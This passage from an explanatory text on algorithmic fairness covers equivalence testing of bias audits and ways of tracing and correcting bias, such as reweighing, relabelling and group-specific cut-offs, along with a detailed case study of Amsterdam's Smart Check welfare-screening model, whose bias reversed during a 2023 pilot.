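has to lie between −Δ and +Δ. Suppose a court will tolerate an average difference of one month between the sentences a model recommends for two groups. If the estimated gap is 0.5 months with a standard error of 1, an ordinary test finds no significant difference. But the range runs from −1.1 to 2.1 months, so the model fails the equivalence test. With far more cases, the standard error might fall to 0.2. The same gap would now be statistically significant, but the range would be 0.2 to 0.8 months, and the model would pass.

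A company is more likely to pass an ordinary test if it collects too little data. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends that regulators use equivalence tests, because these require the company to show that its model is within the tolerance.

Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's 0.067 places as their tolerance for rankings. Their first sample was too small, so they collected a further sample four times as large for hiring. The combined gap was 0.008 places with a standard error of 0.027, which rules out any gap larger than 0.008 + 1.645 × 0.027 = 0.052 places. They can therefore exclude an effect as large as Lukk's for hiring, but not for lending or triage, where the smallest gaps they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places.

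Their results for ratings are less reassuring than "none of 36" suggests. Black names got about 0.05 points more than white names in both hiring and lending, and both confidence intervals excluded zero before the correction for multiple tests. Lukk and Törnberg found small advantages in the same direction, so the difference is probably real, though probably too small to matter much. But the tolerance came from an earlier study's result, whereas an auditor of a sentencing model would have to base it on how much extra prison time is acceptable.

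### Judging a reported pass or fail

A reader of an audit can ask these questions:

1. Which cues did the auditor change? A pass on names doesn't cover dialect, and an average over several cues can hide opposite effects.
2. Did the model pick up the cue? If it can't tell which group a name suggests, the test may have compared two versions that were the same to the model.
3. Did the test copy the real task? A model that will rank applicants needs a ranking test, and one that will assess defendants one at a time needs realistic files, including statements in the defendants' own words.
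4. What happened to ties, refusals and "unknown" answers? They may conceal a preference that appears once the model has to choose.
5. Did the auditor rotate the order and repeat the requests? Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that reordering the options changed anywhere from none to 73% of a model's choices.
6. Did every group get equally strong cases? When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower. The cause was a scheduling error that had attached Black names to weaker applications. After they dealt the names out evenly, the gap was 0.01 points in the other direction.
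7. How small a gap could the test detect, and who chose the tolerance? If the audit reports a failure, is the gap larger than the placebo's and large enough to matter?
8. Which version of the model did the auditor test, and when? *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) put the same questions to the same dated version of GPT-4.1 a year apart. The advantage for people with an elite education fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. None of the nine effects changed significantly on its own after correction, but together they pointed to a real change, even though the version's name had stayed the same.

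## Finding the cause in the training data and correcting it

A test that finds a gap doesn't reveal where it came from. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error rate into noise, misfit and variance. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make, because the recorded features don't settle the outcome. Misfit (they call it bias) is the extra error from a type of model that can't follow the true pattern, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Variance is the extra error due to the accidents of a particular training sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in these parts, as in this invented case:

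| | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 9% | 7% | 2 |
| Misfit | 3% | 3% | 0 |
| Variance | 12% | 6% | 6 |
| Total error | 24% | 16% | 8 |

Three-quarters of this gap comes from variance, so the builder should look for more cases from group A before trying anything else.

To estimate the variance, the builder trains the model on samples of different sizes and plots each group's error. The curves usually follow error = αn^(−β) + δ, where n is the number of cases and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Suppose group A's error is 24% with 1,000 cases, 18% with 4,000 and 15% with 16,000. Each fourfold increase halves the error above 12%, so δ is 12%, the sum of A's noise and misfit. If group B's δ is 10%, a gap of 2 points would remain however many cases the builder collected.

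Chen and colleagues tried this on census records of 32,561 people, with a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. Increasing the training data from 1,000 to 10,000 cases cut the gap between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%. In their main test, the model missed 38.8% of high-earning men and 44.8% of high-earning women. The researchers estimated from the learning curves that unlimited data would narrow this 6-point gap to about 4 points. The gap in false positive rates was about 8 points, and more data would not have narrowed it.

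When more cases won't help, the recorded features may describe one group better than the other. Chen and colleagues looked for subgroups in which the gap was unusually wide. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In all other jobs, the figures were 54% and 46%. The features probably explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and recording managerial jobs in more detail might help. A builder who instead suspects that the model is too simple can train a more flexible type of model on the same data and see whether the gap narrows.

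All of this assumes the labels are correct, and Chen and colleagues left biased labels out of their study. *Conscientious Classification* (2019), a guide for data scientists, also lists discrimination in the data and a target that is only a proxy for the outcome of interest. Plotting errors against sample size can't reveal either problem, because a model with more arrest records just gets better at predicting arrests. The builder needs a measurement from another source, such as the drug-use surveys that cast doubt on drug arrest records.

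| Cause | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few cases from one group | That group's error keeps falling as the sample grows | Collect more cases |
| Missing features | The gap is concentrated among certain kinds of people, and more cases don't help | Record new features |
| Wrong type of model | A more flexible model narrows the gap | Change the model |
| Wrong target | Scores match the label in every group but not the thing that matters | Train on another label |
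| Biased labels | An independent source disagrees with the labels more for one group | Get better labels, or else resample, relabel or reweigh |
| A feature that means different things in different groups | The same value goes with different behaviour | Drop or repair the feature |

### Tracing a gap to particular records

An influence function estimates how a model would change if one training record were missing, without retraining it. Write θ for the model's internal numbers and L(z) for its error on record z. Removing z from n records changes θ by about

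Δθ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) measures how the error on z changes when θ changes slightly, and H measures how sharply the error on the whole dataset rises as θ moves away from its trained value. Multiplying Δθ by the gradient for each person in a group and adding the results gives the change in that group's total error.

A simple model shows how this works. It gives all ten people in its data the same score, their average label. Groups A and B have five members each, and one member of A and three of B have the label 1, so the score is 0.4. If the error is ½(score − label)², then the gradient is score − label and H is 1. Removing someone with the label 1 changes the score by an estimated (0.4 − 1)/10 = −0.06, close to the −0.067 that retraining would give. The gradients add up to 5 × 0.4 − 1 = 1 in A and 5 × 0.4 − 3 = −1 in B, so removing the record lowers A's total error by about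 0.06 and raises B's by the same amount.

*IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calculates this for every training record. It gives less weight to records that raise the disadvantaged group's error and lower the other group's, then retrains the model, with a limit on how much accuracy the model may lose. One version gives all these records the same reduced weight, and another chooses a weight for each. Across 28 comparisons (seven datasets, each with four measures of unfairness), the first version cut the gap by more than half in 17 and the second in 19. One of the datasets was the flawed COMPAS file.

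A record can contribute to a gap even if it is accurate. In the crude model, every record with the label 1 has the same influence, regardless of the person's group or whether the label is true. The calculation also measures error against the recorded labels, so it can't detect a bias that affects all of them. It is probably most useful for deciding which records to check. If the most influential ones come from a single police district, someone can find out what happened there.

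### Changing the target

The best evidence for changing the target comes from health care. American hospitals and insurers use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used score in 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of an academic hospital. Patients in the top 3% qualified automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, although the score did not use race as an input.

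The makers had trained the score to predict the next year's medical costs, and it predicted them well for both races. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients' costs were about $1,800 a year lower than those of white patients with the same number of illnesses. Poverty makes it harder to see a doctor, and Black patients have reasons to trust the health system less. Accurate predictions of cost therefore understated how ill Black patients were. The model would have passed a calibration test against its own label, medical costs. The researchers found the problem because they also had diagnoses, blood pressure readings and laboratory results.

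To measure the harm, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients of both races at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure assumes an ideal score with no racial gap in health, and no actual model reached it. The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label.

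| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of spending nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The patients it selected accounted for less of the spending and more of the illness, which is a drawback only if the programme is meant to find expensive patients. The makers of the original score confirmed the problem in data on 3.7 million patients. They and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with white patients at the same score, by 84%.

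Doctors had corrected little of the bias, even though they could see patients' records as well as the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if enrolment had depended on the score alone. This is a reason to doubt that judges would correct a biased risk score.

Diagnoses also depend on seeing a doctor, so the new labels probably still understate Black patients' illness. Courts have a harder problem, because they have no equivalent of a laboratory test to detect offences that nobody reported. The makers of a bail model can at least train it on failure to appear, which courts record themselves.

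### Collecting more cases

Adding more cases is the natural way to reduce variance, and it doesn't require giving up accuracy. When Chen and colleagues predicted the ratings in book reviews, the average squared error was 0.358 for female authors and 0.224 for male authors. Their curves suggested that adding more reviews of books by women, the smaller group, could close the gap completely.

The new cases should come from the same population as the people the model will be used on. Training a separate model for each group is usually a poor substitute. When Chen and colleagues tried this in early experiments, error rates rose for both groups because neither model could learn from the other group's cases.

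Selective labels are a further obstacle for a bail model, because the builder can't collect more outcomes for the kinds of defendants whom judges nearly always detain.

### Resampling, relabelling and reweighing

A builder who can't get better labels can change how the existing ones are used in training. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes several ways to do this. Each method makes group and label statistically independent in the training data, so that every group has the same rate of each label.

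Suppose a training set covers 1,000 past defendants. Group A has 400 members, of whom 200 (50%) are labeled high-risk. Group B has 600 members, of whom 180 (30%) are labeled high-risk. The overall rate is 38%. If group and label were independent, 152 members of A and 228 members of B would be labeled high-risk.

Reweighing leaves every record as it is but gives it a weight:

w = P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label)

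The numerator is the share of the file that this combination would have under independence, and the denominator is its actual share.

| | People | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, high-risk | 200 | 0.4 × 0.38 = 0.152 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 152 |
| A, low-risk | 200 | 0.4 × 0.62 = 0.248 | 0.20 | 1.24 | 248 |
| B, high-risk | 180 | 0.6 × 0.38 = 0.228 | 0.18 | 1.27 | 228 |
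| B, low-risk | 420 | 0.6 × 0.62 = 0.372 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 372 |

The fitting program multiplies its error on each record by the weight, so a mistake about a high-risk member of B counts 1.27 times as much as it would unweighted. The weighted rates are 152/400 and 228/600, both 38%.

When a fitting program can't use weights, resampling produces the same counts by copying some records and dropping others. The builder can choose those records at random. Kamiran and Calders also tried choosing borderline cases, on the theory that prejudice most often determines the outcome there.

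Relabelling changes the labels themselves. The number of changes needed in each group is

M = gap × (size of A) × (size of B) / total = 0.2 × 400 × 600 / 1,000 = 48

The builder trains a preliminary model, relabels the 48 high-risk members of A with the lowest scores as low-risk, and relabels the 48 low-risk members of B with the highest scores as high-risk. This again gives 152 and 228. It also labels 48 people as having reoffended when there is no record that they did, which would be hard to defend in court.

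Kamiran and Calders trained an ordinary decision tree on census data to predict who had a high income. The share of men predicted to have one was 16.5 percentage points higher than the share of women. Deleting sex from the data didn't reduce the gap, which was then 16.7 points. Resampling borderline cases cut it to 3.3 points but lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 84.3%. Relabelling did about as well. Reweighing usually left a larger gap but kept accuracy high. It is also the least intrusive of these methods and is included in AIF360, a public software toolkit. Amsterdam used reweighing on its welfare-screening model.

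Kamiran and Calders rightly altered only the training data and tested on unaltered records. But if the labels are biased, those test records are biased too. A corrected model may then score as less accurate because it no longer reproduces the bias.

*An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (2018) points out that an imperfect model can still discriminate after training on data without discrimination, because its errors may be unevenly distributed across groups. The builder therefore has to repeat the tests on the retrained model.

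*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared Kamiran and Calders's weights with equal weights on 11 datasets. The trade-offs between accuracy and fairness that the models could reach did not differ significantly. A search program that tried 1,000 sets of weights found some that did better. The comparison favours the search, though, because the study's measure gives higher scores to a wider range of trade-offs, and Kamiran and Calders's formula produces only one set of weights.

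They also describe how a gap can shrink without helping anyone in the disadvantaged group. In their example, a model approves three of the four applicants in one group and neither of the two in the other. After reweighing, it approves one of the four and still neither of the two. The gap in approval rates falls from 75 percentage points to 25 and accuracy stays at four correct decisions out of six, but a qualified applicant in the larger group is now rejected.

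### Who pays for equal rates

*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in simulated medical data with accurate labels, using 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people for each combination of group sizes and base rates. In one combination, a minority making up 20% of the population had a base rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% in the majority. Reweighing raised the minority's false negative rate from 30.7% to 36.8%, or 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 minority members. The gap between the groups' false negative rates narrowed from 10.3 points to 2.1, but 74% of that apparent improvement came from the minority's rate getting worse.

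Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a builder who checked only accuracy and the gap would have seen nothing wrong. The minority's rate rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points across all six types of model tested. A decision tree had almost no gap until reweighing created one of 4.3 points.

The cause is easiest to see in a logistic regression that includes group membership as an input. In such a model, reweighing multiplies the predicted odds for everyone in a group by the ratio of the group's two weights. In the example of 1,000 defendants, this ratio is 0.76/1.24 = 0.61 for group A and 1.27/0.89 = 1.43 for group B. For a member of A with a predicted risk of 60%, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.92, which lowers the risk to 48%. For a member of B, a predicted risk of 45% rises to 54%. If the court flags everyone above 50%, it now flags the member of B instead of the member of A.

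Both groups move towards the overall rate, but the smaller group moves further because the overall rate is closer to the larger group's own rate. In the simulations, when the group with the higher base rate was the majority, its false negative rate rose by only 2 points, which accounted for 15% of the reduction in the gap.

Reweighing can harm a minority or correct an error, depending on whether the labels are accurate. If the minority really has more cases of a disease, reweighing denies some of its members treatment. But women from ethnic minorities are less likely to be screened for postpartum depression, so the records may understate how many have it. If they do, reweighing would raise these women's scores and correct part of the error.

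In a criminal court, a flag harms the person who receives it, so the correction harms different people. If a group with a high arrest rate gets lower scores, fewer of its harmless members go to jail, but the court misses more of its reoffenders. Harmless members of the other group become more likely to be flagged. A small group with a low arrest rate would be harmed most. In the simulations, the flagging rate for a minority with a base rate of 7% rose from 4.7% to 6.4%.

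Kamiran and Calders's weights are right if the groups' true reoffending rates are equal. Suppose 60% of each group in the example reoffend, but police catch five-sixths of the reoffenders in A and half of those in B. The recorded rates are then 50% and 30%. Reweighing correctly removes the difference, but it sets both rates to 38%, well below the true 60%. If the recorded rates are true, the same weights make the model underestimate A's rate and overestimate B's.

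If the true rates lie in between, the builder can correct part of the difference by weighting each cell by its desired count divided by its actual count. For example, to bring the high-risk rates to 44% for A and 34% for B, the weights are 0.88 for A's high-risk members and 1.12 for its low-risk members, and 1.13 and 0.94 for B's. The builder should state which true rates the weights assume and test how much the results change under other assumptions.

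### Repairing features

Reweighing corrects the relation between the labels and the group, but the features can also be distorted. If police arrest members of group A twice as often for the same conduct, four earlier arrests in A reflect about the same conduct as two in B. Michael Feldman and colleagues proposed a way to repair such features in 2015. The builder ranks each person within their own group on the feature, then replaces their value with one that is the same for everyone at that rank in both groups.

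| Rank within the group | Arrests in A | Arrests in B | Repaired value for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quarter | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Middle | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Upper quarter | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The repair keeps the order within each group, but the feature by itself no longer reveals which group someone belongs to. The builder can also move the values only part of the way. But if members of A really did commit twice as many offences, the repair erases a true difference. Several repaired features may still reveal the group in combination, because the method treats each one separately. Every new defendant's record needs the same repair, so the court has to know the defendant's group when it decides.

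Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested two other methods that transform features to hide group membership. One removes the features' correlation with the group, and the other re-encodes the whole record. Neither gave a good trade-off between accuracy and equal error rates, and the re-encoding lost a lot of accuracy.

### Adjusting the threshold instead

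In 2016, Moritz Hardt and two colleagues proposed setting a different cut-off for each group without changing the data or the model. Reweighing can have the same effect. In the logistic regression above, flagging everyone over 50% after reweighing is the same as flagging members of A over 62% and members of B over 41% before it. A builder who sets the cut-offs directly can choose them to equalise the false positive rate, or whatever measure the auditor has picked, instead of accepting those that result from reweighing.

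Hardt and his colleagues wanted to equalise both the false positive and true positive rates across groups. A single cut-off per group usually can't do this exactly, so some decisions have to depend on chance. Chen and colleagues consider such lotteries unethical for scoring how ill a patient is, and using them to decide who goes to jail would be at least as hard to justify. Allowing a small gap between the groups' rates can make a lottery unnecessary, as a tolerance of 5 percentage points did in one of Cruz and Hardt's examples.

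Researchers have since claimed, in hundreds of papers, to improve on separate cut-offs. Cruz and Hardt argue that many of the comparisons were unfair, because the rival methods often had a better underlying model or were allowed to leave a gap that the cut-offs had to remove completely. To compare the methods on equal terms, Cruz and Hardt took each model trained for fairness and set its cut-offs for accuracy alone, which showed how good its scores were. They then adjusted the cut-offs of the most accurate model to every level of tolerance for a gap.

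The researchers trained 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from the US census, and left out COMPAS because of its faults. At every level of tolerance for differences in error rates between groups, the most accurate model, given a separate cut-off for each group, matched or beat all the others. On three of the five main census datasets, that model had come from a fairness method, but the method had helped by producing better scores. Theory also supports this result, because if a model's scores are close to the best possible, adjusting its cut-offs is close to the best way to equalise its error rates.

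This is strong evidence for cut-offs when the data are ordinary tables and the labels are right. Cruz and Hardt did not test Kamiran and Calders's reweighing, but Ionescu and colleagues also suggest that separate cut-offs may suit a builder who wants equal error rates. Cut-offs leave the score unchanged, so a judge who sees it can still read it as a risk. They also work when the builder can't access the training data. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about models that companies rent from outside suppliers.

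Adjusting cut-offs can't correct a wrong target or biased labels, because the builder chooses the cut-offs using the same records. In the earlier example, both groups had an actual false positive rate of 20%, but uneven policing made the recorded rates 27% and 33%. Equalising the recorded rates would have made the actual rates unequal. A builder who has good reason to distrust the labels should therefore change the target or correct the training data before setting cut-offs.

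Separate cut-offs also require the court to know each defendant's group and to treat two people with the same score differently because of it. Kamiran and Calders designed their methods to avoid this by using group membership during training, so the finished model doesn't need it. Whether the law permits either correction is a separate question, but a defendant could detect a different cut-off much more easily than reweighted training data.

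## A corrected model in use: Amsterdam's welfare screening

Amsterdam built a model to screen welfare applications and tested it for bias. It then reweighted the training data, tested the model again and tried it on real applicants. The correction seemed to work, but in the live trial the bias returned in the opposite direction. Outsiders can rarely follow a public system this closely. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of five years of decisions at a public employment agency, notes that few independent evaluations of such systems exist.

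Most of the evidence comes from journalists at Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records with them. As Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains, the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. The city couldn't reproduce its own split between training and test cases, so small differences in these figures deserve little weight.

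### Smart Check and its first test

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city official quoted in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted its model, Smart Check, to take over this first screening so that there would be fewer investigations and a higher share of them would be justified.

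Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that Smart Check used 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. None was a protected attribute, and the builders also left out obvious proxies such as postcode. The type of model used let staff see how it reached each score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

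The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations. More than half had the label "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The model therefore learned from people who had already looked suspicious to someone. The city also admitted that the label left room for subjective judgment.

For the first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The original model had these rates:

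| Measure | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |

Among people whose applications didn't warrant an investigation, the model was 1.7 times as likely to flag non-Dutch applicants as Dutch ones. But when it flagged a Dutch applicant, it was wrong more often than when it flagged a non-Dutch one. It was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

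The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

The test data are also odd. Dividing the table's last row by the false positive rate gives the share of sound applications, which is 40% for non-Dutch and 53% for Dutch applicants. The other 60% and 47% were therefore labelled as deserving an investigation, many times the 7% that caseworkers flagged. Either the test set consisted mostly of suspicious cases, or the people labelling it applied a much looser standard than caseworkers did. In either case, the results may not hold for ordinary applicants.

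### The measure the city chose

The city decided to equalise the share of all people in each group who were wrongly flagged (the last row of the table), because it wanted to spread the burden of groundless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because it thought this measure gave too much weight to the model's efficiency and too little to the effect on vulnerable groups.

The chosen measure is easier to calculate than a false positive rate, because investigators have to check only the flagged applications. For a false positive rate, they would also need to know how many unflagged applications were sound.

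This measure has a weakness. It depends on the base rate, because it equals the false positive rate multiplied by the group's share of sound applications. With the shares above, making it equal for both groups would leave a non-Dutch person with a sound application about 1.3 times (0.53/0.40) as likely to be flagged as a Dutch person with one. The false positive rate would have been the better choice for a city worried about investigating people without cause.

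### Reweighing by nationality

The city then reweighted the training data in the same direction as Kamiran and Calders's formula. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. It did the reverse among the other cases.

This worked on the city's measure, as Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrongful flags, and so did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry still contained that sentence in September 2025, two years after the model went out of use.

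The city had corrected only for nationality. Men were as likely as before to be wrongly flagged, and the gap between the false discovery rates of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighing widened that gap. The city didn't notice because its bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children.

### The 2023 pilot

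In mid-2023 the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. The register dates the pilot from April to July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of both gaps in the first test.

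The model also failed at its main task. It sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigation.

The project team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to defend an algorithm with "enormous bias". Twenty months before the pilot ended, a council of welfare recipients and advocates had urged the city to stop. They argued that screening every applicant this way was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

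### Why the bias reversed

Reweighing may have reversed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants by overcorrecting, since it raised Western applicants' scores and lowered non-Western applicants' scores. But the gap between men and women also reversed, and the city never corrected for sex, so something else probably changed between the test and the pilot.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low, which convincingly explains the extra flags. Suppose half the training cases deserved an investigation but only 7% of real applications do. The model's odds are then too high by a factor of (0.5/0.5)/(0.07/0.93), or about 13. A score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27, which the correction reduces to 0.096, a real risk of about 9%. An application would have to score 0.93 to have an even chance of deserving an investigation. This is a rough estimate, because 7% is the share that caseworkers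 flagged and nobody measured the true share. The low cut-off also doesn't explain why the wrongful flags shifted to different groups.

The applicants may have changed. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) study the case where a group's base rate changes but the characteristics of people with the same outcome in that group are distributed as before. False positive and false negative rates then stay the same, because each is calculated only among people with one outcome. Flagging rates and false discovery rates change, and so does Amsterdam's measure, because it depends on the share of sound applications.

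Their result can be used to check this explanation. After the correction, equal shares of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged, which implies a false positive rate about 1.3 times as high for the non-Dutch. If nearly everyone in the pilot had a sound application, the city's measure would be almost the same as the false positive rate, and the non-Dutch would have fared about 1.3 times worse. Instead, the Dutch fared worse. A change in base rates could have caused this reversal only if the share of non-Dutch applicants with sound applications was even further below the Dutch share than in the test.

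That reasoning fails if the people within each group changed in other ways. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022) states that, for a gap in error rates to carry over, people with the same group and outcome must have the same distribution of features in both places. Amsterdam's data probably didn't meet this condition, because the people the city had investigated and cleared must have looked suspicious to someone, unlike most ordinary applicants with sound applications.

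The labels could also have changed between the first test and the pilot. A flag counts as wrongful when a member of staff decides that the application didn't need investigating. Experts made that decision in the first test, and enforcement staff made it on live cases in the pilot. If the enforcement staff cleared women and Dutch applicants more readily, the model would appear biased against both groups. The city had found the same pattern of wrongful flags in its caseworkers' screening, which fits this explanation but is weak evidence for it.

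Finally, 1,600 applications is a small sample. Suppose they came from 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%. The gap of 3.3 percentage points would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 6.9, so chance alone could produce it. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the same 22% difference would be a gap of 6.6 points, and the interval (2.0 to 11.2) would exclude zero.

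The totals that Lighthouse Reports obtained are enough to settle only some of this. They count each group's errors in the training, first-test and pilot data, so they can be used to calculate confidence intervals and to check whether error rates changed or only base rates did. The pilot's false positive rates are still unreliable, because staff normally processed unflagged applications without an investigation. The totals use a single cut-off, so they can't be used to work out how a higher one would have divided the errors between groups. They don't include a second opinion on the labels. They also cover only one attribute at a time, so nobody can use them to check a warning from Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, that the corrected model might still discriminate against women with a migration background.

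### Whether one measure must get worse as another improves

When base rates differ between groups, the impossibility results rule out equalising every fairness measure at once, but they don't rule out reducing the gaps on several of them. Lighthouse Reports overstates this when it compares correcting bias to whack-a-mole and argues that reducing the gap on one measure is mathematically guaranteed to increase it on another.

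Amsterdam faced a trade-off because its two gaps ran in opposite directions. Flags on Dutch people were already wrong more often, which means they had a higher false discovery rate. Reweighing raised the scores of people with a Western nationality, most of them presumably Dutch, and so added weaker cases to the Dutch flags. It also removed the weakest cases from the non-Dutch flags. As a result, the gap in wrongful flags narrowed while the gap in false discovery rates widened.

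By contrast, PATTERN, the federal prison score, gives Black men both a higher false positive rate and a higher false discovery rate than white men. A slightly higher cut-off for Black men should lower both rates and narrow both gaps, as long as men with higher scores reoffend more often.

A more accurate model can also narrow every gap. Suppose better features, which may not exist, allowed Smart Check to flag 454 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants and 400 of every 1,000 Dutch ones, with 100 of the flags in each group being wrong. Using the base rates from the first test, the gap in false positive rates would fall from 18 percentage points to 6, the gap in false discovery rates from 6 to 3, and the gap in flagging rates from 18 to 5. The city's own measure would be equal for both groups.

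Lighthouse Reports also calls the harm to parents unavoidable, but no theorem implies this. The city could have calculated weights for combinations of nationality and parenthood. Some of those combinations would have contained few of the 3,400 training cases, so their weights would have been less reliable.

### Retesting and monitoring

The first test was the best part of the city's procedure, because it exposed the bias before it harmed anyone. The corrected model needed a similar trial on new applications. Instead, the city seems to have judged it on the same applications that had revealed the bias. Experts had re-examined only the people flagged by the original model, so anyone flagged only by the corrected model may not have had the same check.

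*Retiring Adult* (2021) found that models corrected in one US state were unpredictably fair in another, although fairness was more stable over time than accuracy. Amsterdam's move from past investigations to all applicants was probably more like a change of state than a gap of a few years, so there was reason to doubt that the correction would carry over.

During the pilot, the city should have left a random share of the applications to caseworkers. If wrongful flags on women had risen in both groups, the likely cause would have been the applicants or the labelling, whereas if they had risen only among the applications the model screened, the cause would have been the model. The Pulitzer Center story reports that a human reviewed the same applications during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports' technical account says the model had fully replaced the old process, so there was nothing to compare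 it with. The register supports the technical account, since it describes staff checking applications after the model had flagged them.

The team also needed a written rule for stopping. It knew that bias it couldn't correct would end the project, but the published accounts mention no numerical limit. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. Showing that would require an equivalence test, and the pilot was too small for one. If 15% of each group are wrongly flagged and the largest acceptable difference between groups is 3 percentage points, a fair model needs about 2,400 people per group for an 80% chance of passing. That is about 4,850 applications, or nine months to a year at the pilot's pace. The team's request for 12 months was therefore reasonable, though it could have used that time for a trial in which the model's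 flags didn't affect applicants.

A model that passes still needs monitoring. A common method is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which keeps a running total. Each month it adds the gap minus the tolerance, resets the total to zero if it is negative, and raises an alert if the total reaches a set level. With a tolerance of 3 points and an alert level of 5, monthly gaps of 2, 5 and 6 points give totals of 0, 2 and 5, which triggers an alert in the third month.

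*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tested such a monitor on 21 models whose outputs the researchers had adjusted for fairness. Nine still had gaps above the usual limit of 0.1, and the monitor flagged them almost at once. Five met the limit at first, and the monitor flagged them seven or eight steps into a simulated shift. It never flagged the other seven, including one whose gap peaked near 0.13, because the excess didn't last long enough. The researchers chose the size of each shift, so these results don't measure how often real corrections fail.

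The monitor should also record which group is worse off, because a gap that goes from 3 points against men to 3 points against women has the same absolute size. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) therefore reports the change in each group's own rate alongside the change in the gap. It also shows, with census data, that weighting the population differently can alter the measured change even when the records and predictions stay the same. An auditor comparing a first test with a pilot has to make sure both describe the same population.

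After ending the pilot, Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. In the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a draft letter to the city council from about 2024, Groot Wassink describes a plan to find out how much bias affects the city's welfare checks. Staff would keep checking people who raise suspicion and also check others chosen at random. The random checks would show how often each group has something wrong when people aren't selected on suspicion, which neither Smart Check's training data nor its pilot could show.

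## Controlling the training data of language models

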